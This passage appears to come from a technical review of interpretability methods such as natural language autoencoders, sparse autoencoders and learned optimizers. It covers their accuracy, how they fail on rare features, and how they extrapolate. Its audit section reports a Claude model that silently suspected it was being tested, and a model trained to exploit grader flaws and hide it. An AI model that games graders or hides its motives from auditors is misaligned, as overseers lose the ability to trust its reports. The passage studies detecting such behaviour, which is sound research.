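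They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true. In practice, they read descriptions for their themes and put more weight on a specific claim if it recurs. The rule is sensible, but they could test it only on claims about the text. A false claim about the model's reasoning might recur simply because neighbouring activations are similar.

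The reconstructor is a weak check on individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim increased the loss more than deleting a false one, but the results for single texts were noisy.

Lek and colleagues checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the preceding text. Some of the unsupported claims could still be correct descriptions of what the model had inferred. The descriptions also carried a lot of information, because another model that read only the description could pick the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

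### Starting from false descriptions

Since the first stage of training uses Claude's guesses, an NLA might just learn to imitate their style. A July 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which Lek and colleagues and Denamganaï both cite, tested this by starting one NLA from guesses in which Claude had been asked to make every statement false, and another from ordinary guesses.

| Starting descriptions | FVE after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
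|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. Ordinary training also made claims less accurate as reconstruction improved.

A few correct words may explain most of the reconstruction. Even when trying to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that learned from only the final paragraph of ordinary guesses reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned.

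Reinforcement learning removes some errors. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, it disappeared within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping reconstruction. A false statement that varies with the activation can help reconstruction, and training then rewards keeping it.

This experiment used one small model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's setup. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more correct claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. But Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, and false or unsupported claims and writing errors increased in all three as reconstruction improved. The problem may therefore be worse in smaller models,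 though differences in the judges and training data could also explain some of the disagreement.

### Evidence from audits

NLAs have nevertheless led auditors to facts they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples there with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

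In another case, a code tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. A separate method, which traces the influence of SAE features on the output, supported this explanation.

The descriptions also indicated that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check the model's beliefs directly, but the signs became less common when researchers made the tests more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards thinking it was being tested.

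Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used edited descriptions to steer the model. In one example, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned the planned word. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran the reconstructor on both descriptions, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The steering succeeded about half the time, and when it did, the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

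In a second test, the prompt told the model that even numbers earned a reward, though the user had asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This shows that the reconstructor's directions affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the original descriptions were true, because the reconstructor, like HyperSteer, turns words into directions. A direction from "reward" to "penalty" might change the answer even if the verbalizer had misread the activation.

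The most direct test of usefulness involved a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the hidden motive without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

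The NLA in this test started as a copy of the altered Haiku model, so its information about the grading flaws could have come from its own weights. But an NLA trained on a later layer did not give the flaws as the explanation, which suggests that the activation mattered too. The source of the hint matters little to an auditor who wants to find the motive.

Denamganaï tested whether readers could use descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. Each false account differed from the true one in one or two claims. A score of 0% means the evidence was no more useful than evidence from a different conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. A language model that read the NLA's descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which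 conversation an activation came from. This fits the audits, where a correct theme was often enough to suggest what to investigate next.

Descriptions can sometimes be more useful than the original text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. It usually did better reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the original writing. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the writing, did much better than Qwen did with either, so an auditor with a stronger model may not need the descriptions for these tasks.

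### Which errors a search could fix

Bazzani and Mossing tracked several test scores through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. Scores for finding a secret word and for noticing an artificially added concept kept rising for most of training. Scores for describing how the model solved a mathematics problem and for revealing a book's period then fell, even though reconstruction was still improving.

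They suggest three reasons why a description might leave something out:

- The information isn't in the activation.
- The information is there, but including it doesn't help reconstruction enough.
- Including it would help, but the verbalizer hasn't learned to do so.

Only the third is an amortization gap. A search over descriptions might therefore find more secret words, but it could make descriptions of mathematical reasoning worse, as longer training did.

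It is often hard to tell which reason applies. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. In a similar system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge as independent work, a probe could read the first digit of every two-digit answer to simple sums, but only 52% of the descriptions contained that digit. The activations contained the information in both cases, which rules out the first reason, but nobody searched for a description that included the information and had a lower loss.

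Because reconstruction may not reward the right information, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accurate claims during a final 50 steps of training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA detected fewer artificially added concepts. When they had used such supervision throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by giving vague descriptions.

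Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, the noisy copy might be about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word "horizontal" then rules out (0, 1), so it lowers the loss and earns a reward. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

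| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those of the retrained NLAs, so the extra false claims in the retrained NLAs' descriptions weren't needed to convey the information. But most of Flow-NLA's claims still had no support in the text.

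## Why rare features can be lost unnoticed

Most test scores for one-pass tools are averages over many queries, and training minimizes an average loss. A rare feature affects an average so little that a tool can fail on it completely and still score well.

### What a low average allows

Suppose query i makes up a share pᵢ of all queries and has a gap of Gᵢ. The average gap is

e = p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + p₃G₃ + …

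Gaps are never negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. This means that pᵢGᵢ ≤ e, and therefore

Gᵢ ≤ e/pᵢ

A small average gap usefully limits the gap on a common query, but not on a rare one. Suppose the average gap is 0.01 and a gap of 1 means total failure. A query that makes up a tenth of the total then has a gap of at most 0.1. For a feature that comes up once in 10,000 queries, the bound is 100, which rules out nothing. Total failure on this feature adds only 0.0001 to the average, so a hundred such features could fail completely without pushing the average above 0.01.

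The bound applies only to true gaps, which can't be negative. When researchers compare a tool with a poor solver, some measured gaps are negative and can cancel out large positive ones. The same arithmetic also holds for any loss that can't be negative, such as an SAE's reconstruction error, so it covers errors from missing dictionary directions as well as encoder mistakes.

The bound allows failure on rare features but doesn't imply it, because a network can handle a rare query using what it learned from common ones. For example, HyperTransport expressed visual concepts that were absent from its training data about as well as interventions fitted to each concept. An SAE shares less between features, because each latent has its own encoder weights and direction and learns mainly from the activations on which it is active. Rare features should therefore be more at risk in SAEs, and most of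 the direct evidence also comes from SAEs.

A feature's strength matters as well as its frequency. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes a synthetic test in which some features are active on 2% of inputs with a typical strength of 1, and others on 20% of inputs with a typical strength of 0.2. Leaving out one of the rare, strong features adds about 0.02 × 1² = 0.02 to the average squared error, while leaving out one of the common, weak ones adds about 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. Features that are both rare and weak are most at risk because leaving them out adds the least error.

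### Concepts without a latent of their own

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of getting a latent. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they ran the model on a prompt that named it and had Claude explain the five most active latents. A person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

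Concepts that were common in the training text nearly always had a latent, and rare ones often had none. The chance of having a latent reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This held for all three SAEs, which had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents for a 50% chance. Many of the added latents died, so the largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

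Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The reconstructions may still have included the other boroughs, because several latents can identify a concept together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. An auditor who searches the dictionary for a single concept could easily miss such a combination.

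Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use frequency to prove a guarantee for common features. Suppose every activation is a sum of a few true features. A dictionary with m directions could represent the m most common features exactly, and would then make errors only on activations that contain a rarer one. The best possible loss is therefore at most proportional to T(m), the sum of the frequencies of all the remaining features. A feature much more common than T(m) can't have a large loss, for the same reason as in the bound above. Under some further conditions, they proved that any dictionary with a loss within a constant factor of the best recovers every feature for which

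pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of m, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees 10 times as many. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees. However, the theorem doesn't require the coefficients to come from a one-pass encoder, and a weak encoder might not reach a low enough loss.

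Results on real models fit this picture. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, and more common features were more likely to persist. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers franchise. The largest SAE had separate latents for these. Someone who looked only at the smaller SAE might label its latent "transformation" and not notice that it also responds to the robots.

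### Tests with known frequencies

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 active at a time. The features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most frequent.

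An SAE could miss the rarer half of the features with almost no effect on its explained variance, because feature activity is concentrated in the common ones. With these frequencies, the most common tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of all feature activity, and the rarest half for less than 1%.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a control in which every feature was active on 1 in 160 inputs. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so uneven frequencies probably caused most of its failures in the main test. The other types did even worse than in the main test, so rarity can't be the main reason they failed. BatchTopK, for example, recovered just 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

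In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues repeated their synthetic comparisons with a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common feature has a weight proportional to 1/k. Common features were also stronger. The results help separate the effect on inference from the effect on dictionary learning. The table gives approximate average correlations with the true features.

| Given to the methods | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
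|---|---|---|
| True codes (deeper encoders) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True dictionary (best scores) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither (range across methods) | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

Uneven feature frequencies made the task easier when the methods had the true codes or the true dictionary, and harder when they had to learn both. Per-instance sparse coding still performed best when learning both, but by a smaller margin than with equal frequencies. This suggests that uneven frequencies mainly harm dictionary learning.

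The evidence about very rare features is weak, though. O'Neill and colleagues did not report scores by feature frequency, so we can't tell which features improved. If this test used 16 features, as their main experiments did, even the rarest was probably active on more than 1 input in 20.

### When rarity helps

Rarity also helps, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard SAE can fully recover the true features if they are all extremely rare, but generally fails otherwise. The proof assumes that the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, and that the directions of any two features are at least 90 degrees apart.

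One of their examples uses the same three directions as before, at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the measurements along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives exactly the right answer. If all three features are active, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the measurements are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After the ReLU, the second and third features are missing, and the first has less than half its true strength.

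Only part of this loss is an amortization gap. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same activation, and a solver would return roughly those values. It would still find two features, while the encoder finds one.

The theorem assumes that every feature is equally frequent, so it is about how many features are active at once. It gives no guarantee for one rare feature among many common ones. Whenever the rare feature is active, the common ones interfere with it as much as they would with any other. Its rarity mainly benefits the other features, because it seldom interferes with them.

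Rarity can even make a latent less reliable. Suppose a feature is present in 1 of every 10,000 activations, and interference wrongly triggers its latent in 1 of every 1,000. About 10 of every 11 times the latent fires, it is a false alarm. A higher threshold would prevent many of these false alarms, but the latent would also miss the feature when it is weak.

Interference should be the bigger problem when many features are active at once and every feature has a latent and plenty of training examples. In that case, making all the features rarer would help. Lack of training should matter more when a feature's frequency is well below one divided by the number of live latents, or when the feature appears too few times for the SAE to learn its direction.

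A large SAE will probably run out of latents before it runs out of examples of a rare feature. For instance, Vafaii and colleagues compared their method with Gemma SAEs that had up to 524,288 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens. A feature that occurs once in 524,288 tokens would appear about 15,000 times in that text, which should be enough to learn one direction. But if the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Gemma, the feature would have only about an even chance of getting a latent, even if every latent were live.

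### Making rare features count for more

One remedy is to train on a narrower subject. If a medical feature appears in 1 of every 10,000 activations, and medical text makes up 1% of the data, training on medical text alone raises the feature's frequency to 1 in 100. Failing completely on it then adds 0.01 to the average loss instead of 0.0001. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on medical text learned more specific and interpretable medical features than Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text. This remedy may not work for a model's concealed goal, which might not belong to any one subject.

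*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) combines narrower training data with a different loss, which replaces the ordinary average with

(1/t) × log(average of exp(t × loss))

A larger t gives more weight to the worst cases. Suppose 9,999 queries have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 1. The ordinary average is 0.0101, so the failure barely changes it. With t = 10, the new loss is about 0.12, and the single failure gets two-thirds of the weight in training. But very noisy activations also have a high loss, so training may put weight on cases that no dictionary could explain.

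Other methods adjust training for each latent instead of changing the data. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sparsity penalty that is heavier for frequently active latents and lighter for underused ones. This spreads activity over more latents, but a latent that correctly represents a rare feature also looks underused, so the lighter penalty could make it activate too often.

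Vafaii and colleagues instead correct for the slower learning of rare features. Their method roughly divides each update by how often the feature is expected to be active, and they proved that this gives rare and common features the same learning rate near the solution. On synthetic data, the method detected rare features with few misses or false alarms.

A larger dictionary, the most obvious remedy, may still give a rare concept an unreliable latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests how consistently latents activate on texts similar to those that normally activate them. Latents in SAEs with larger dictionaries were less consistent on average, even after the researchers adjusted for how often each latent activated.

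### Reporting the gap by frequency

A test on randomly chosen queries may not include the rare feature at all. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the chance of never seeing a 1-in-10,000 feature is about 90%. Even if the feature does come up once or twice, its effect disappears in the mean. Testers therefore need to sample rare features deliberately and report the gap separately for each range of frequencies. This hypothetical tool has an average gap of only about 0.007:

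| Frequency in training | Share of queries | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.005 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 9.9% | 0.02 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.9 |

The frequencies should come from the tool's training data, because they determine how many examples of each feature the tool has trained on. Nobody knows the true feature frequencies of a real language model, but the frequency of a concept in the training text can substitute for them, as in the tests on Claude 3 Sonnet. A new combination of common features needs its own row, since the combination's frequency in training is zero.

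Within each range, every feature should count equally, or the more common ones will still dominate. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) proposes an error measure of this kind, calculated by scoring how well an SAE reconstructs each feature's contribution and then averaging over features. On synthetic data with uneven feature frequencies, this measure correlated strongly with how consistently SAEs learned the same dictionary, while ordinary squared error did not.

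Testers should also report the total loss for each range, because the gap does not include loss from features missing from the dictionary. Some failures are unrelated to rarity, such as those of the activation oracles that learned to ignore a secret word present in nearly all their training activations.

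## How learned optimizers behave on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers have seldom tested interpretability tools on queries far outside their training data. They have done this much more often with learned optimizers, which amortize a different kind of search. When researchers train a neural network, a hand-written rule such as Adam turns each new gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) into a small change to the network's parameters. This happens thousands of times per training run. A learned optimizer replaces the rule with a second network:

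parameters ← parameters − U(gradient, other measurements)

In plain gradient descent, U multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size, while in a learned optimizer it is a neural network. In an outer process called meta-training, the optimizer's builders use U to train many models, measure how well those models perform, and adjust U to improve the results.

### Unrolling a sparse-coding solver

An early example amortizes the same problem as an SAE's encoder. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, started from ISTA, the iterative solver described earlier, whose rounds all have the form

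α ← shrink(Wx + Sα)

W measures the activation x along each direction, and S corrects for overlaps with directions that are already active. ISTA calculates both from the dictionary. Gregor and LeCun's learned ISTA (LISTA) runs a small fixed number of rounds, each treated as a network layer. It learns W, S and the amount of shrinkage by training to reproduce the codes that a slow solver found for the training inputs.

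*Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) reports that LISTA can need only a tenth as many layers as ISTA needs iterations. Gregor and LeCun also unrolled a faster solver, and their learned version reached the same error with a tenth of the computation.

The earlier directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8) illustrate where such a speedup can come from. Suppose every training activation contains exactly one of them, with strength 1. A single layer then gives the right answer every time:

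coefficient = ReLU(5 × measurement − 4)

For the activation c, the measurements are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the layer turns them into 0, 0 and 1. ISTA needed about 95 rounds to rule out a and b here. But the layer outputs 2, 4 and 6 if c has strength 2, and three zeros if c has strength 0.5. ISTA finds only c in both cases.

Gregor and LeCun accepted this tradeoff. They wanted good codes only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and they did not guarantee that LISTA would approach the best code if run for more rounds than in training.

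Later theory describes what LISTA would need to be more reliable. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) cites 2018 work that gave conditions the learned parameters must meet for LISTA to work for all sparse codes. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) proves that if a deep LISTA converges to the solver's answer, its last layers must be ordinary ISTA rounds with learned step sizes. So a network that is accurate on every input must end with layers very close to the hand-written rule.

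The dictionary can also change. In *Ada-LISTA*, Aberdam, Golts and Elad (2020) added different random noise to a dictionary of 70 directions for each signal. LISTA still beat ISTA when the noise was weak, but lost its advantage when the noise was stronger. Because LISTA did not receive the dictionary as an input, it could not distinguish signals that needed different answers. The data was not unfamiliar, since LISTA had trained on signals from noisy dictionaries. A network that also received the dictionary did about as well as LISTA did with a single fixed dictionary. It still beat ISTA when every signal came from a new random dictionary, although its lead shrank as the number of active directions rose from 4 to 12.

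### VeLO and its limits

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), from Google, was a far larger attempt to build a general-purpose learned optimizer. Its meta-training used about 4,000 months of computing time on Google's TPU chips, and the tasks included image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimizers. In VeLO, a larger network receives the current training loss and the fraction of training completed, then sets the weights of a tiny network that updates each parameter.

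On 83 small test tasks similar to the meta-training tasks, VeLO was always faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times faster. Metz and colleagues also reported several failures, all on tasks very unlike those in meta-training:

- VeLO fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Few meta-training tasks were even 5% of that size.
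- It did worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the longest in meta-training. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, 46,000 steps of VeLO beat 184,000 steps of the usual optimizer, but runs of 200,000 steps or more gave worse results than shorter ones.
- When it took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. Every meta-training run had started from random parameters.
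- Meta-training included no reinforcement learning. With one such method, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, but less well than with Adam. With another, it only learned to stand still.

The learned optimizer VeLO performed gradually worse as models grew. It matched a heavily tuned Adam on smaller vision transformers but began to fall behind on those with about 300 million and 650 million parameters.

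Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, a public benchmark. They used a speed score on which 1 means fastest on every task. Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19 for reaching a target on the training data. On held-out data, VeLO scored 0.71 and Adam 0.24, perhaps because VeLO overfitted the training data less.

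VeLO was also sensitive to the planned number of training steps, which the user has to enter, although Metz and colleagues had said VeLO needed no tuning. Entering 75% of the actual number allowed it to reach the training target on one task but made it miss the target on another.

Rezk and colleagues attribute their results partly to weak generalization, since the original 83 tasks were closer to those used in VeLO's meta-training. But Metz and colleagues had found that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons tasks, so the results also depend on Adam's settings. Rezk and colleagues suspect that their version of Adam had a better learning-rate schedule.

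### Better transfer from smaller optimizers

Newer learned optimizers transfer better and take far less compute to train. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes an optimizer meta-trained in 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of tiny images. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the models in meta-training, and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It also remained stable in a run of 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any in meta-training.

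Part of the improvement came from giving the network less to do. VeLO sets its own step sizes, while Celo2 has the user set the step size and rescales every update to a standard size. If the network outputs an update a thousand times too large on an unfamiliar task, the rescaling corrects its size. Celo2 also uses a processing step from Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer.

More varied meta-training helped as well. Moudgil and colleagues multiplied the small models' parameters by random factors, which changes the gradients and so imitates a wider range of tasks. In a simpler version of Celo2, this reduced the loss on a 30-million-parameter language model from 4.417 to 3.812. The number of tasks can't be the whole explanation, though, because VeLO was meta-trained on far more tasks and transferred less well to large models. *Celo* (2025), the paper on Celo2's predecessor, leaves how the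 choice of meta-training tasks affects performance to future work.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for failures on long runs. An optimizer's errors accumulate during a run, so later steps are the most likely to go wrong. But meta-training normally starts every run from random parameters, so the optimizer gets too much practice on early steps and too little on late ones.

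Huang and colleagues' method, ELO, saves the state at which a run reached its lowest loss and starts most later runs from a saved state. On its own, this made meta-training unstable, so the learned optimizer also begins by imitating a hand-designed one and gradually stops. ELO raised a simple learned optimizer's accuracy on a vision transformer from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. Celo2 with ELO also outperformed Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. They acknowledge that their optimizers still generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

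The ranking of learned optimizers depends on the tasks. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) compares several learned optimizers on 12 tasks that the paper's own optimizer had not trained on.

| Optimizer | Average gain over Adam with standard settings |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | +5.32% |
| VeLO | +4.46% |
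| Gradient descent with momentum, tuned for each task | +3.72% |
| Adam, tuned for each task | +2.91% |
| μLO, another learned optimizer | +0.38% |
| Celo2 | −6.01% |

Celo2 may have done badly because the user has to find a good step size for it. The new optimizer can only output weighted mixtures of past gradients, which also limits how badly it can fail. For the two language models, it updated only some of the parameters, and Adam updated the rest.

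Choi and colleagues also report that their optimizer matched Adam on BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters. Both optimizers reached a loss of 7.410, while a version of BERT with 4 million parameters reached a loss below 4. A much larger model should do better, so neither optimizer is likely to have trained BERT-Base properly.

### Extrapolating in one pass

Learned optimizers work in many steps. Howell (2026), in *Model of Models*, compares a one-pass network with an iterative method on the same unfamiliar tasks. In the simplest experiment, each task is a wave,

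y = A sin(x − φ)

with an amplitude A between 0.1 and 5. Both methods receive ten points on the wave and have to predict the rest. The one-pass method is a hypernetwork that outputs the weights of a small network for that wave. The iterative method, MAML, starts from learned weights and improves them with gradient steps on the ten points. Howell then tested both on larger amplitudes and on higher frequencies, where the training frequency counts as 1. The table gives the mean squared error.

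| Test waves | Hypernetwork | MAML, 5 steps | MAML, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude 0.1–5 (as in training) | 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| Amplitude 5–6 | 0.0030 | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| Amplitude 6–7 | 0.0232 | 1.859 | diverged |
| Frequency 1.2–1.5 | 3.80 | 1.78 | – |
| Frequency 1.5–2 | 8.22 | 3.74 | – |

As the amplitude increased, the hypernetwork got worse gradually, while MAML with 20 steps broke down completely. Howell attributes this to MAML's fixed step size, which was too large for the bigger errors. Extra steps therefore made a bad update rule worse, and a smaller step size might have prevented the failure. Relative to its starting point, the hypernetwork actually deteriorated faster than MAML with five steps. Its error grew about 77-fold and MAML's about 15-fold, but it had started so far ahead that it was still 80 times more accurate. (It had also trained on about four times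 as many waves. With equal training, its lead on familiar waves fell from several hundredfold to about 34-fold.)

The frequency shift reversed the ranking. The hypernetwork's error was about twice MAML's, and at the highest frequencies the hypernetwork did worse than predicting zero everywhere, which gives an error of about 4. MAML barely beat that baseline. Howell notes that the hypernetwork's wrong predictions came with no sign of uncertainty.

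An amplitude of 7 scales up a familiar function, whereas a new frequency changes the function's shape. We therefore learn little from a query's distance from the training range unless we also know what kind of change it involves.

The hypernetwork did poorly on two harder problems. In one, it received 512 bytes of a document and produced an adapter, a small set of changes to a language model's weights. The adapter achieved only 14% of the improvement the model got from having the same 512 bytes in its input, and only 11% for a model three times larger. Larger adapters raised this share from 5% to 21%, so some of the loss came from the adapter's limited size rather than from amortization. Fitting an adapter to each document by gradient steps gave worse results than using no adapter.

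The other problem was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The hypernetwork solved 11.5% of new puzzles that used rules from its training, and none of the evaluation puzzles, whose rules were new.

Howell proposes predicting such outcomes by checking how many examples the hypernetwork needs before its error levels off. Three examples were enough for the waves, which have two unknowns. For documents and grid puzzles, the error never levelled off within the available context. The hypernetwork won or tied on every task where its error levelled off and lost on the others, but the comparison covers only six tasks.

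### Simulators that differ from reality

Amortized Bayesian inference has a similar problem when its simulator is wrong (misspecified). Researchers simulate data for many values of an unknown quantity, train a network to infer that quantity from the data, and apply the network to real measurements. If the simulator leaves something out, the real data can be unlike anything in training.

Suppose a simulator produces 10,000 measurements scattered around an unknown value, always with a variance of 1. The network receives their average and their variance, and should simply return the average, which is typically off by 0.01. Now suppose that it instead learns

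estimate = average + 0.1 × (variance − 1)

In the simulations, the measured variance is almost always between 0.97 and 1.03, so the extra term increases the typical error by only about 1%, and training barely penalizes it. If the real measurements have a variance of 4, the same term shifts the estimate by 0.3, which is 30 times the network's expected error.

Amortization causes the shift of 0.3. An exact calculation based on the same simulator would avoid that shift and return the average, but it would give an uncertainty of 0.01 when the correct figure is 0.02. This much smaller error comes from the simulator, so only a better simulator could fix it.

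Kelly and colleagues narrow the training data around the real observation, so they need that observation before training ends. Their method therefore loses some of the advantage of a network that can answer any query immediately.

The same situation can arise when researchers train an interpretability tool on one model and apply it to a fine-tuned version. If some property of the activations was nearly constant during the tool's training, the training loss hardly limits how the tool responds when that property changes.

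### With and without feedback

These results suggest that a one-pass explainer will also tend to get worse as queries move further from its training data, and that some changes will do much more harm than others. Rescaling can remove an unfamiliar difference in size, as Celo2 does with its updates and activation oracles do with the activations they receive. Simple rescaling doesn't help if a fine-tuned model represents a concept in a new direction, a change more like Howell's change of frequency.

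Varied training should help explainers, as it helped Celo2, and activation oracles did improve when Karvonen and colleagues added training tasks. But VeLO's record suggests that a large set of training tasks is not enough if it leaves out the kind of change the tool will face in use.

The comparison is also weaker because learned optimizers get feedback as they run. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Amortized Inference* that learned optimizers take gradients as input, while hypernetworks take observations. Gradients come from the loss on the new task, so even when that task is unfamiliar, every step gives a learned optimizer new information about which changes would reduce the loss. VeLO also receives the loss itself, so it could respond if the loss starts to rise. An SAE's encoder or an activation oracle gets no such feedback, so learned optimizers may make amortization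 look more robust than it is for explainers.

In other ways, though, a learned optimizer's job is harder than that of an SAE's encoder. The encoder makes only one prediction per activation, while each of the optimizer's errors changes the starting point for the next step, so small errors can build up over 200,000 steps. But rough updates can still be useful because many different updates can lower a loss, whereas a roughly correct explanation may still name the wrong feature.

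A learned optimizer's failures are also easier to notice than a verbalizer's, because anyone training a model with VeLO can see when the loss stops falling and switch to Adam.

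## Extra computation at query time, checks and cost

The user of a one-pass tool can also switch to a slower method, provided the tool has a loss to check. Refinement often takes the least computation, because it starts from the network's answer and improves it only for the current query.

### Refinement step by step

Refinement usually works as follows:

1. Run the network to get a first answer, a₀ = g(q).
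2. Calculate the loss on this query and the direction in which it falls fastest.
3. Move the answer a little in that direction, leaving the network's parameters alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, such as a limit of k steps or an improvement of less than 0.1% in the last step.
5. Return the answer with the lowest loss so far.

The first answer is one of the candidates in step 5, so refinement can't make the loss worse. But it can be slow, even when the first answer has a low loss. With the earlier directions a, b and c, and the activation (0.6, 0.8), ISTA takes about 95 rounds from zero before only c is left. It takes about 6 rounds if the encoder outputs 0.9 of c, but about 190 if the encoder outputs 0.6 of a plus 0.8 of b, even though that output has a loss of only 0.14 and the all-zero answer has a loss of 1.

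### Training with refinement in mind

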